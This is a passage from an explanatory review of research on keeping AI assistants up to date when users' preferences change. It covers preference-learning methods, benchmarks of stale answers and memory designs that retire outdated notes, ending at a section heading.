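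This tolerance for low values of γ may not carry over to harder problems. At γ = 0.5 the data are equivalent to about 60 equally weighted comparisons, which is apparently enough to learn eight parameters, but a language model has far more to learn.

For the language-model tests, Son and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. One dataset used survey questions on global issues, with answers recorded by country. The labels started with American opinions and moved gradually to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-Stationary DPO reached accuracies above 60% on the final opinions, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods and 50% for guessing. Writing the time step into each prompt hardly helped ordinary DPO, so a model doesn't necessarily learn to discount old comparisons when the prompts include their time steps.

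Other tests simulated the change by switching the reward model that labelled the comparisons. In one, PairRM supplied the labels before the change and ArmoRM supplied them after it. Son and colleagues varied the date of the change and the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed. Discounting helped most when the change was recent and the models disagreed often, with gaps of up to 20 percentage points. When there was no change, it performed as well as ordinary DPO.

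Discounting may have carried no penalty in the stationary case because it removed little of the data's benefit. A discount factor of 0.95 reduced 10,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 3,900. If the benefit of data grows with the square root of its logarithm, as Aouad and colleagues found for reward models, that reduction loses only about 5% of the benefit. Someone modelling a single user from 50 comparisons could discard much less data without a noticeable penalty.

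The size of the simulated changes matters more for judging these results. Son and colleagues report that discounting merely matched ordinary DPO when the labels changed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, though in one dataset it had an advantage at 70% if the change came late. Repeated surveys of real people don't suggest that they reverse most of their preferences within a few months. On this evidence, ordinary training copes with moderate drift when judged by average accuracy. But a good average can hide serious errors on the few preferences that did change, where a user would notice them.

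In the last dataset, the basis for the labels changed from helpfulness to safety. For sudden changes in this dataset, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the time of the change, which they had chosen. A change at step 81 gave a γ of about 0.76. With real users, a developer would have to guess when preferences changed, and the right γ would differ between a person who had just changed jobs and one who hadn't.

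The labels in this experiment moved from helpfulness to safety. If they had moved the other way, the same method would have trained the model to neglect safety, and this would have counted as success under the accuracy score. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for continually updating language models, asks whether high-level safety constraints should take priority over new preference data. A similar question arises for individual users. Giving older instructions less weight would weaken Alice's instruction about fast food first, although she meant it to outlast her later requests.

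### Learning during use

Non-Stationary DPO trains once on stored, timestamped comparisons. The resulting model is fixed, so it starts to fall behind again on release. Online methods keep learning from the people who use the system, which requires those people to react to what it does but doesn't require timestamps.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model on users' follow-up messages. The model recalculates how likely each word of its previous answer would have been if it had seen the follow-up message in advance. If a word becomes less likely, training makes the model use it less in future answers. For example, if a user asks for a more formal version of an email, "Hey" becomes less likely.

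Kleine Buening and colleagues tested changing preferences by having another language model play a user who reversed a preference after 250 interactions, for instance from concise and casual answers to detailed and professional ones. The trained model soon reversed its behaviour too. In a separate test, it learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. These results suggest that training can undo an old preference without erasing everything else. However, the simulated users told the model what was wrong with its answers, while a real user may just stop asking. The researchers also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

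Feedback is also limited by what the system shows. *PREFER* (2026) tested this with personalised review summaries for a simulated reader whose interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Two versions of the system followed the change with a lag, but the one that selected review passages partly at random recovered better. A system that shows only what it predicts the reader will like collects little evidence about anything else, so it can keep following an old preference even with continual updates.

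*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) reports the most extensive of these experiments, which used real ratings with artificial reversals. The data came from 1,500 people who had rated answers from 21 language models. A small model first learned from part of these ratings. The researchers then inverted all the ratings of some users, so that each of these users' favourite answer became their least favourite. In the second phase, the model chose one of four answers for each request and saw only the rating of the answer it chose. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data. The "greedy" method keeps updating but always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating.

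| Users with inverted ratings | Random choice | Never updated | Greedy | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

When three-quarters of users had their ratings inverted, the model that never updated did worse than choosing at random. An outdated model can therefore be worse than none, but this result follows almost entirely from the experiment's design. With stable users, the model beats random choice by 0.11. Inverting someone's ratings turns that advantage into a disadvantage of similar size, so if 75% of users change, the expected difference is 0.25 × 0.11 − 0.75 × 0.11, or about −0.055. The measured difference was −0.057. A milder change of taste would lower the model's performance much less.

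PEARL's main innovation is that it can become less certain about a user's preferences. Many online learners keep a tally of how much evidence they have about each combination of features and only add to it, so they never become less certain, like the Bayesian learner in the averaging example. PEARL reduces the tally when its prediction error for a user exceeds its recent average for that user, and only for features of the answer it has just shown. If someone who liked long, formal answers starts to want short ones, the learner should become less certain about length without relearning formality. Removing this mechanism lowered the average rating from 0.641 to 0.616 when half of the users had their preferences inverted.

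The experiment on real ratings didn't test that kind of partial change, because inverting all of a person's ratings reverses their preferences for formality and length together. PEARL's advantage also took repeated passes through the data to appear, and real users don't repeat the same conversations ten times. After one pass with ratings inverted for half of the users, PEARL and the greedy method were statistically tied. With ratings inverted for a quarter of the users, the greedy method was ahead by 1.3 points.

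Repeating recorded ratings also removes response instability, since the same answer gets the same rating on every pass. Even without this instability, PEARL raised its uncertainty after about 40% of interactions. It might explore far too much with people who contradict themselves as often as the participants in the repeated surveys did.

With preferences inverted for half of the users, sliding windows scored between 0.544 and 0.560, well below the greedy method's 0.601. (The greedy method also had a limited memory, retraining on at most the latest 2,000 ratings.) The windows probably did badly because they covered all the users together. The largest held 1,000 ratings, fewer than one per person, so it discarded most of the information about each user. Windows worked well in Son and colleagues' synthetic test, where all the comparisons came from one shared set of preferences. An assistant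 with many users should therefore probably decide what to forget separately for each of them.

### Detecting a change

Theoretical work on duelling bandits examines what any online method could achieve. A duelling bandit repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one the user prefers. It is usually scored by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best fixed option. *ANACONDA* (2022) explains why this measure fails when preferences change. Suppose option 1 is best for the first half of the rounds and option 2 for the second half. A learner that always picks option 1 does about as well as any fixed choice, so its regret is small, even though it picks the worse option throughout the second half. Similarly, a developer who evaluates an assistant against the best single setting for the whole year could miss a change in the user's preferences.

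An agent's regret, which is its loss compared with choosing the best option at each moment, grows with the number of times preferences change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, designed an algorithm whose total regret over T rounds with K options and S changes is of the order of √(SKT), and proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. The unavoidable regret therefore doubles when preferences change four times as often.

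Ideally, a learner would respond only to changes that affect which option it should choose, but *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) proves that this is sometimes impossible. In some problems, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss will fall towards zero, even though one option always beats every other and none of the shifts is significant. The proof doesn't apply to preferences that follow a consistent ranking with regular differences in strength, a class that includes the Bradley-Terry model. So whether a learner can safely ignore small changes depends on how orderly the person's preferences are.

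### Drift combined with strong optimisation

None of these experiments measures how drift and overoptimisation compound. Son and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in all their language-model tests and measured how well the models ranked pairs of existing answers. A model can rank such pairs correctly and still write bad answers after heavy optimisation for high scores.

Researchers mostly study the two failures separately. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes them as two ways a learned reward can fail, each with a different remedy, and points out that penalising divergence from the starting model fixes neither. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, calls the field's interaction with continual learning "largely unexplored".

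No published experiment appears to vary the amount of drift and the strength of optimisation together. The nearest evidence is a side test in which Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy varied how much of the data the model learned from before half of the users' ratings were inverted. The greedy method's final score fell from 0.634 with a quarter of the data to 0.592 with three-quarters. More training on old preferences made recovery harder, but the test did not vary how hard the system optimised. Using more data at the start may also have left less for learning afterwards.

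Researchers could run the missing experiment by repeating the 2022 study of overoptimisation, in which a gold reward model stood in for human judges, and replacing that model with a different one partway through data collection. They would then train smaller reward models on mixtures of old and new labels, and optimise language models against each by varying amounts. If the score from the new gold model peaked at a lower divergence from the starting model when more of the labels were old, drift would be making strong optimisation harmful sooner. If old labels instead lowered the score by the same amount at every divergence, the effects of drift and overoptimisation would add together, and developers could deal with them separately.

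## Tests of AI assistants on users whose preferences have changed

An assistant that works from saved notes or past conversations can still act on a user's old preference even when it has evidence that the preference has changed.

Suppose someone who likes long explanations starts a demanding job and begins to prefer short ones, but their assistant keeps writing long ones. The assistant may have failed to find the conversation about the job, found it without inferring that the preference had changed, or inferred the change and written a long answer anyway. Only the first is a failure of memory, but the user gets the same bad answer in all three cases.

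Researchers can distinguish forgetting from failing to update by including the old preference among the possible answers. A model that has forgotten the user should pick the old preference no more often than other wrong answers. Researchers can also ask about preferences that stayed the same, since forgetting should lower accuracy on every question, while a failure to update should lower it only on questions about preferences that changed.

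### Life events that imply a new preference

HorizonBench, the test for which Li and colleagues collected their survey data on life events, uses both methods. In its November 2026 version, language models generated six months of chat history for each of 360 simulated users. A history averages about 4,300 messages, roughly the length of a 400-page book. The generating program records each user's preferences throughout. When a life event changes them, one conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences, but later conversations may reveal them.

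One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup, she responds well to being comforted with stories and imagery. Her restaurant then burns down, she wins a heritage award, and by late November her record shows that she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a "confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies: a story, a three-step plan, some reflective questions, a list of quick tips and a message of empathy. All five suit the situation, but only the plan matches her current preference.

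The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, 59% of them about preferences that have changed. To remove questions that could be answered without the full history, Li and colleagues showed 45,006 candidates to five models without it and kept only those that all five got wrong. If the models had guessed independently, all five would have missed about a third of the questions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In fact, only 9.4% were missed by all five, so the text the models saw must often have pointed to the right answer. In the questions that remain, the reply that looks most natural is usually wrong, and a model that ignores the history can easily score below the 20% expected from guessing.

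Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below 20%. Accuracy averaged 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, a gap of 2.7 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, but their results aren't independent because they answered the same questions. When models were wrong and the old preference was available, they picked it 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

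Both effects are modest. Out of 100 answers about changed preferences, about 75 were wrong. At these rates, roughly 22 of the wrong answers would be the old preference, compared with 19 if wrong answers were spread evenly across the incorrect options. A bias toward the old preference therefore explains only about three answers in 100. The models also got 72% of questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of the difficulty does not come from preferences changing.

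The excess of old-preference errors also comes almost entirely from one of the three language models that generated the histories. The rate was 38.2% for questions generated by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three generators. The 25% baseline is questionable because it assumes that all the wrong replies are equally likely to be chosen. The old preference came from the user's history, while the generator chose the other wrong replies to contrast as much as possible with the right one. A better baseline would be how often the same models choose the old preference without seeing any history.

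HorizonBench may also understate the problem. Models that score close to the guessing rate can't show much of a gap, because guessing works equally badly for every question. The five models that scored above 40% had an average gap of 4.2 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was 6.9. Li and colleagues also generated shorter histories in which the user had last expressed the preference no more than two weeks before the question. The average gap in this set was 5.7 points. Forgetting alone wouldn't explain why the gap persists, or even grows, in shorter histories.

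Multiple-choice tests can also hide an assistant's reliance on old preferences. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, questions about changed preferences in two formats. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both, but old preferences accounted for 82.1% of its failures when it wrote its own answers and only 29.4% when it picked from a list.

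Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, turned 120 HorizonBench questions into open-ended requests and had a language model judge which preference each answer expressed. The answering system had notes that recorded every change, including the old and new values. Without any repair, 30.8% of its answers expressed the current preference and 29% expressed the old one. About 42% of the answers that missed the current preference therefore expressed the old one, compared with 29.2% in the main test, which used different models and questions.

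### Adding one sentence about the change

To find out where models go wrong, Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions about changed preferences, they cut each history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. In a third version, the user also said outright that the preference had changed and what it was now.

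| What the model saw | Astra: correct | Astra: chose old preference | Argon: correct | Argon: chose old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations plus the sentence | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Cutting the typical input from 117,000 tokens (word fragments) to 5,300 didn't help either model, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. The added sentence raised Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Without it, both models chose the old preference in more than half of their wrong answers on the shortened histories, about twice the rate expected if errors were spread evenly. This is much stronger evidence of a failure to update than the average over the 25 older models.

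The sentence named the new preference, so a model might have chosen a reply just by matching words. Li and colleagues checked this on 195 of the questions with a paraphrase that avoided those words. Astra's accuracy still rose by 16.9 points. Argon's rose by only 6.7 points, and an irrelevant remark about clearing out an email inbox raised it by 4.6. Much of Argon's gain may therefore have had nothing to do with the information, although the small sample makes this very uncertain.

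Astra still got 51% of the questions wrong when the user had stated the change. When it saw single replies with no history, it correctly named the preference behind 82% of them, so unclear replies can't account for most of these errors.

How a user announces a change may also matter. Some of the 200 histories already contained later conversations that expressed the new preference. In those, Astra's accuracy still rose from 35% to 52% when the user explicitly said that the preference had changed. In another experiment, Li and colleagues rewrote the o3-generated histories so that users stated both old and new preferences plainly. The average accuracy of the 25 models rose only from 27.0% to 27.9%, while the old preference's share of errors rose from 38.2% to 49.7%. The clearer wording seems to have made the old preference easier to find too. A user may get better results by saying "I've stopped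 wanting stories" than by only asking for a plan.

### Whether the new preference follows from the event

These results count against the models only if a reader could reasonably infer the new preference. For 60 questions, Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference, the user's messages about the life event and the five possible values. A majority chose the intended new value for 86.7% of the questions, and all three chose it for 70%. But the annotators knew which preference to consider and were shown the relevant messages, so their task was much easier than inferring the new preference from the whole history.

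Some of the models' errors come from debatable questions. On the 42 questions where the annotators were unanimous, Argon scored 76.2% with the full history, compared with 63.5% on the larger sample. Astra scored only 33.3% on the unanimous questions, and the 25 older models averaged 29.9%, so debatable questions account for few of their errors.

Real people are less predictable than the simulated users. A language model generated each life event together with the preferences it would change, so the links between them are ones a language model is likely to generate. A real restaurant owner might want stories more than ever after a fire. In Li and colleagues' survey, most events didn't change preferences by their main definition. An assistant that inferred a new preference from every promotion or illness would often be wrong, and would be stereotyping its users. HorizonBench penalises some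 of these errors through its questions about unchanged preferences, but it gives no credit for asking the user, which may be the best response when the evidence is indirect.

### Searching the history for evidence of a change

Long histories take a lot of computation to process, so many assistants first search them for relevant passages. Li and colleagues tried four ways of replacing the history with ten messages: BM25, a standard method of ranking text by shared keywords; two methods that compare meanings; and taking the ten latest messages. All four lowered accuracy for each of the five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. The share of errors that matched the old preference rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%.

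A search can easily miss relevant evidence. Mei Ling's request for encouragement before a debate shares few words with a conversation about a fire, but many with earlier conversations in which she asked for comfort. BM25 found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

Even when the user states the new information directly, search may not rank it above the old information, because both statements concern the same subject and so resemble the question. In tests on real facts, *StaleBench* (2026) found that similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

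Li and colleagues also tested Mem0, a system that uses a language model to extract notes from conversations as they arrive. GPT-4.1's accuracy on changed preferences was 19.9% when it answered from the notes and 19.3% when it answered from the full history. This comparison is weak evidence about Mem0 because both scores are at the guessing rate, and GPT-4.1 was one of the five models whose wrong answers determined which questions stayed in the benchmark.

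The newer models provide better evidence. Astra and Argon were told to write notes of up to 400 words from the relevant conversations, recording any preference that had changed and why, and then to answer from the notes alone. Astra's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Argon's from 58.0% to 42.0%. A model taking notes has to decide what an event implies before it knows what the user will ask. If it leaves out the implication, it can't recover it from the notes when it answers.

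### Recognising a change without acting on it

A model's choice among replies doesn't show whether it noticed the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests recognition and behaviour separately. It has 400 scenarios in which a user's later statement makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. Each pair of statements appears in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, and a model gets three separate requests about the pair.

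Half the scenarios involve a direct conflict, in which both statements concern the same thing. A user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. The other half involve a propagated conflict, in which a change in one part of the user's life affects another. In the main example, a user who cycles to work later mentions breaking a leg. The three requests for this user would be:

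- Recognition: does the user still commute by bike?
- False premise: since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- Application: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

For some of the systems, the table gives the share of requests that a language-model judge accepted. LightMem, a memory system, used GPT-4o mini to answer.

| System | Direct: recognition | Direct: false premise | Direct: application | Propagated: recognition | Propagated: false premise | Propagated: application | Overall |
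|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score among existing systems. In direct conflicts, it recognised 92% of the changes when asked about them but applied only 71%. Qwen3.5-27B applied barely half as many changes as it recognised. A developer who checked an assistant by asking what it knew about a user would therefore overestimate how well it would behave. Propagated conflicts were harder than direct ones for almost every system.

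The very low scores on false premises are harder to interpret. If a user who earlier discussed a broken leg now says they ride every day, the leg may have healed. The latest statement is normally the best evidence of a person's current situation, so a model that accepts it and produces the maintenance plan hasn't necessarily failed to update, though a good assistant might mention the injury and check.

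Chao and colleagues drew STALE's topics from ten categories, only one of which concerns preferences and values. Others concern location, health, work and possessions. The cyclist with the broken leg, for example, probably still likes cycling. An assistant that deleted this preference would pass the test but give worse advice after the leg had healed. Each scenario contains a single change and no later recovery, so the test can't detect this mistake.

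The best model may have had a small advantage, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requests and a smaller Gemini model judged the answers. But the judge agreed with people 95.8% of the time. Sun and He later scored Claude Sonnet 5 with both that judge and GPT-5.5 and got similar results.

### Choosing between old and new statements

In HorizonBench and STALE, models have to infer that the user's preference has changed. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) largely removes that step. In one of its five tasks, the preference changes during a conversation of about ten turns, which is short enough that the model has little to forget. In one example, a user who once disliked music theory later asks to study chord progressions and song analysis, and the model should then recommend material on theory.

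The table shows how often each model's answers still followed the outdated preference. The first column covers models that read the whole conversation, and the others cover models that relied on a memory system.

| Model answering | Whole conversation | A-Mem | Mem0 | LightMem | SuperMemory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16% | 24% | 41% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 50% | 48% | 57% | 38% |
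| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 55% | 52% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 65% | 59% | 70% | 53% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did fairly well when given the whole conversation, but worse with every memory system. The three weaker models followed the outdated preference about half the time with or without a memory system, although SuperMemory helped all three. Asking DeepSeek "Are you sure?" in a follow-up message lowered its accuracy on this task in all four set-ups that Xiang and colleagues tried.

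They also looked at what the memory systems retrieved for Qwen3-8B. When Mem0 returned only the updated preference, the model answered correctly 53% of the time. When it returned both the old and updated preferences, accuracy fell to 26%. A-Mem returned both in almost every case, and the model was right 24% of the time. LightMem returned only the old preference in 71% of cases, so its main problem was retrieval.

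Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the current value of a preference from the internal activity of a model that had been given both the old and current values. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%, out of 21 candidates. With shuffled labels, the probability was at most 6.4%. The model had therefore kept the new information but failed to select it.

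Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input. In a simplified version, the model copies a value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current value has an attention score of c and each of k old values has a score of o, then

P(current value) = 1 / (1 + k × e^(−(c − o))).

Suppose the current value scores one point higher than each old value. With one old value, the model gives the current answer 73% of the time, but with four, only 40%. The current value still gets more attention than any single old value, but the four old values together get more. This fits the finding that Qwen became less accurate as a value was revised more times, but had little trouble with equally long inputs without revisions. It also suggests that assistants will do worst for people who often change their minds.

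Qwen did much worse when a dialogue repeated an old preference shortly before the question, giving an old value in at least 75% of cases. The rate fell to 25.5% when the text marked the repeated preference as historical. An assistant that inserts its saved notes into every conversation may cause the same problem, because each outdated note repeats the old preference.

### Retrieval failures and selection failures

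All these tests show that a model given new information may not use it, but researchers disagree about how often failed retrieval causes the errors. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of STALE's recognition requests, and that 56.1% of the resulting answers were still wrong, which works out to 43% of all recognition requests. The equivalent figure for application requests is 53%. Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, attributed most errors on STALE and three other memory benchmarks to missing evidence. On each of the four benchmarks, the answer was wrong despite sufficient evidence in at most 14% of cases.

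Chao and colleagues checked whether the new evidence appeared anywhere in the top 20 results, while Xiang and colleagues required the retrieved text to be sufficient for the right answer. In a propagated conflict, a passage about a broken leg could meet the first standard but arguably not the second. Either way, a developer would have to check both retrieval and answering, since LightMem's searches missed the new evidence about a quarter of the time and its answers often didn't reflect the evidence it did find.

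The tests also rely on invented changes of mind. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to real use by starting from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. In its tests, even the strongest models reached a ceiling when updating stored information about a user. However, GPT-5.2 wrote the new dialogues that called for updates, and human annotators checked them. None of these benchmarks follows a real person through a change of preference and then has that person judge whether the assistant kept up.

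### Scores of newer models

HorizonBench's main test covered 25 models but none of the latest, and newer models' results vary widely. On the same 200 questions with full histories, Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's score. The previous best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 51.3% on all the questions about changed preferences, although the samples differ. Astra did no better than many much older models, so gains in general ability haven't reliably improved performance on this task.

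Sun and He tested Claude Sonnet 5 on STALE, where it scored 39.5%. It answered from short retrieved extracts, so its score isn't comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%, which came from full histories. The pattern across types of request was similar, though. In direct conflicts, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 61.5% of recognition requests and 63.5% of application requests, but on 21.5% of requests with a false premise.

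Newer models handle simple, explicit updates well. When Guo and colleagues replaced a single value 256 times, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Four reasoning models also found the best decision in at least 88 of 96 planning problems whose constraints had changed along the way.

AI assistants still often fail to work out the current state of things from a complicated history. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 warehouse and software logs in which 2,048 operations moved items among 16 slots, and asked what a slot now contained. Sol was right on 9 of 40 questions and Opus on 18, though both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the final state. A person's preferences rarely change that many times, but they depend on one another, and an assistant with years of conversations would have to infer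 the current preferences from a long series of partial changes.

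## Experiments with memory that revises old preferences

Whether an assistant keeps following an old preference depends partly on what its memory does with the old entry when a new one arrives. Suppose Nora tells her assistant several times in January that she is vegetarian. In May she orders a beef burger for her visiting brother. In September she starts eating fish, which she mentions in passing over the next few weeks, and in October she asks for a dinner suggestion. The table shows how four memory designs handle this information about her diet.

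| Design | After the burger in May | After she starts eating fish | In October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append everything | Several vegetarian entries and one for beef | The same entries plus several for fish | The model has to work out which entries are current |
| Latest entry wins | "Eats beef" replaces "vegetarian" | "Eats fish" replaces "eats beef" | Right about fish, with no record that she avoids meat |
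| Withdraw after a check | "Vegetarian" stays, because one order is too little evidence | "Vegetarian" moves to an archive after repeated contradictions | Right about fish, after a delay |
| Beliefs with evidence, scope and status | "Vegetarian" stays active, and the burger has the scope "for her brother" | "Vegetarian" becomes superseded, and "eats fish, avoids meat" becomes active | Right, if the beliefs are accurate and the model respects the labels |

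Overwriting old preferences is the fastest way to adapt, but it adapts just as fast to an exception. Withdrawing entries avoids this only if the system can tell a contradiction from an exception. *EgoVeil* (2026) describes a system that learns which parts of a wearer's video to hide. A language model compares each new preference with the three most similar stored ones and labels it repeated, contextually distinct, conflicting or unrelated. The system makes the old record inactive only if there is a conflict, in which case it keeps the record but stops retrieving it.

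A changed preference can also undermine notes that never mention it, such as a favourite restaurant the assistant saved because Nora was vegetarian. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store links between notes. When a note is superseded, the system flags the claims that note supports for verification and keeps decisions based on those claims mainly as history. Removing this step raised wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test supplied the links, whereas a real assistant would have to infer them.

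### Append-only memory after a full reversal

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, compared append-only memory with a system that withdraws old entries. TEPA files each piece of evidence under a key, such as "diet". If s observations support an entry and f contradict it, TEPA estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2),

and withdraws the entry if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. By this rule alone, an entry with 20 supporting observations would survive 48 contradictions. A second rule therefore withdraws an entry when fewer than 34% of recent outcomes support it, provided there are at least three. One contradiction is never enough, so the burger does no harm, but a single plain statement that Nora eats fish again wouldn't be enough either. For preferences, Zhou and colleagues used a version called TEPA-Full, which also tries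 out each new entry on up to three test tasks before activating it.

Each run had 160 tasks in four phases of 40, one of which reversed the user's preferences completely. The table gives success rates over 50 runs. Zhou and colleagues report some rates only as differences from TEPA-Full, so the figures marked "about" were calculated by subtraction.

| Memory | During the full reversal | Whole run |
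|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | about 90.8% |
| Append everything | 13.8% | about 67.6% |
| Latest entry wins | – | 68.6% |
| Latest entry wins, with trials | about 63.2% | 86.3% |
| TEPA-Full | 87.2% | 91.0% |

The paper's text compares 68.6% for "latest entry wins" with 83.7% for no memory, a gap of about 15 points, but the first figure covers the whole run and the second covers only the reversal. Over the whole run, the gap is about 22 points.

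During the reversal, the agent with append-only memory succeeded about one-sixth as often as the agent with no memory. The agent with no memory apparently did so well because feedback in the current session usually revealed what the user wanted, leaving little for a long-term record to add. Over the whole run, TEPA-Full led no memory by 0.2 points, which was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that withdrawing old preferences can prevent harm, but not that remembering preferences helped. TEPA's memory did help in a companion test, where an agent had to learn which software tool worked. During that test's reversal, TEPA succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 30.9% for no memory and 21% for append-only memory.

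These tests used fixed programs in place of a language model, so that only the memory would cause differences. A language model that sees both an old and a new preference often picks the new one, so the damage to a real assistant is probably smaller than the 13.8% figure suggests. When Zhou and colleagues used a language model, on questions about updated facts, TEPA and "latest entry wins" both scored 89% and append-only memory scored 58.3%. But on a much longer version of the test, TEPA scored 0% and append-only memory scored 35%.

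TEPA's own bookkeeping takes about half a millisecond per thousand updates. Assigning keys to ordinary conversation would take more resources in practice, but the tests used fixed rules to do this. In the tool test, corrupting 5% of the keys lowered success during the reversal from 95% to 90.8%, and corrupting 20% lowered it to 77.7%.

Some changes in preference have no obvious key linking the new memory to the old one. *TRACE* (2026), which describes another system for withdrawing outdated memories, reports such a failure. A user who had liked familiar destinations and predictable outings later described wandering through new neighbourhoods without a plan. The system stored and retrieved both observations but did not detect the conflict between them, and it kept recommending repeat visits.

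### Running averages for matters of degree

Preferences about tone or length are matters of degree, so a system can average them instead of replacing one entry with another. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) combines an average over a short sliding window with a discounted average of the whole conversation. If the two differ by much more than their usual variation, the system treats this as a change of preference and rewrites its instructions to the model.

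If a preference rises by v with every message, the average of the last five messages lags it by 2v, and an average that discounts older messages by a factor of 0.95 per message eventually lags it by 19v. The difference between the two averages therefore settles at 17v, so slow drift sets off the alarm only if 17v is large enough to distinguish from the noise.

The evidence that this works is thin. Adding the method to four existing memory systems mostly improved their answers on a benchmark of long conversations, but the benchmark tests recall and reasoning about events. The only test with a changed preference was one scripted five-turn conversation, in which the user first wants jokes and then asks outright for detail. Human raters scored the fit of the replies at 4.5 out of 5 with the method and 2.2 without it.

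The method also measures the user's preferred length and information density from the assistant's own replies, so an assistant that writes long answers will record a preference for long answers, whether or not the user likes them.

### Auditing the answer

A model can still give an outdated answer after its memory has been corrected. STALE's prototype memory system recognised 91% of changes but applied only 32%. Sun and He therefore check the answer after the model drafts it.

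One way to catch outdated assumptions is to list what the draft assumes about the user and compare each item with memory. This fails when the draft relies on an old fact without stating it. For example, a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin may get a list of weekend ideas that suits Seattle but never names the city. With GPT-5.5 as the auditor, the check found the outdated assumption in 88% of cases when the user asked about it directly, but in only 38% when the user just wanted advice.

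Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, also lists everything about the user that has changed and checks whether the draft fits each current value. A language model then proposes specific changes, with quotations as evidence. Ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in a single memory entry and that the new evidence is later than the old. The system can then repair the draft, correct the user's mistaken premise, or answer and ask the user to confirm.

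An earlier version of the audit, which lacked the step that proposes and checks changes, raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on STALE from 39.5% to 68.6%. The full version raised it to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls as the full version, but without that step, scored 69.2%, so the step itself seems to add about four points. The audit costs about $0.34 per scenario of three requests and adds about five seconds to an answer.

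The benefit was less clear elsewhere. On the 120 open-ended HorizonBench requests, auditing raised the share of answers that followed the current preference from 30.8% to 45.8%. The control reached 41.7%, which wasn't significantly different from the full system's result. On a harder set of invented scenarios, auditing produced no significant gain. A weak auditor can make results worse. With GPT-4o mini as the auditor, accuracy on ordinary questions about past conversations fell from 60% to 43.3%.

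### Beliefs with evidence, scope and status

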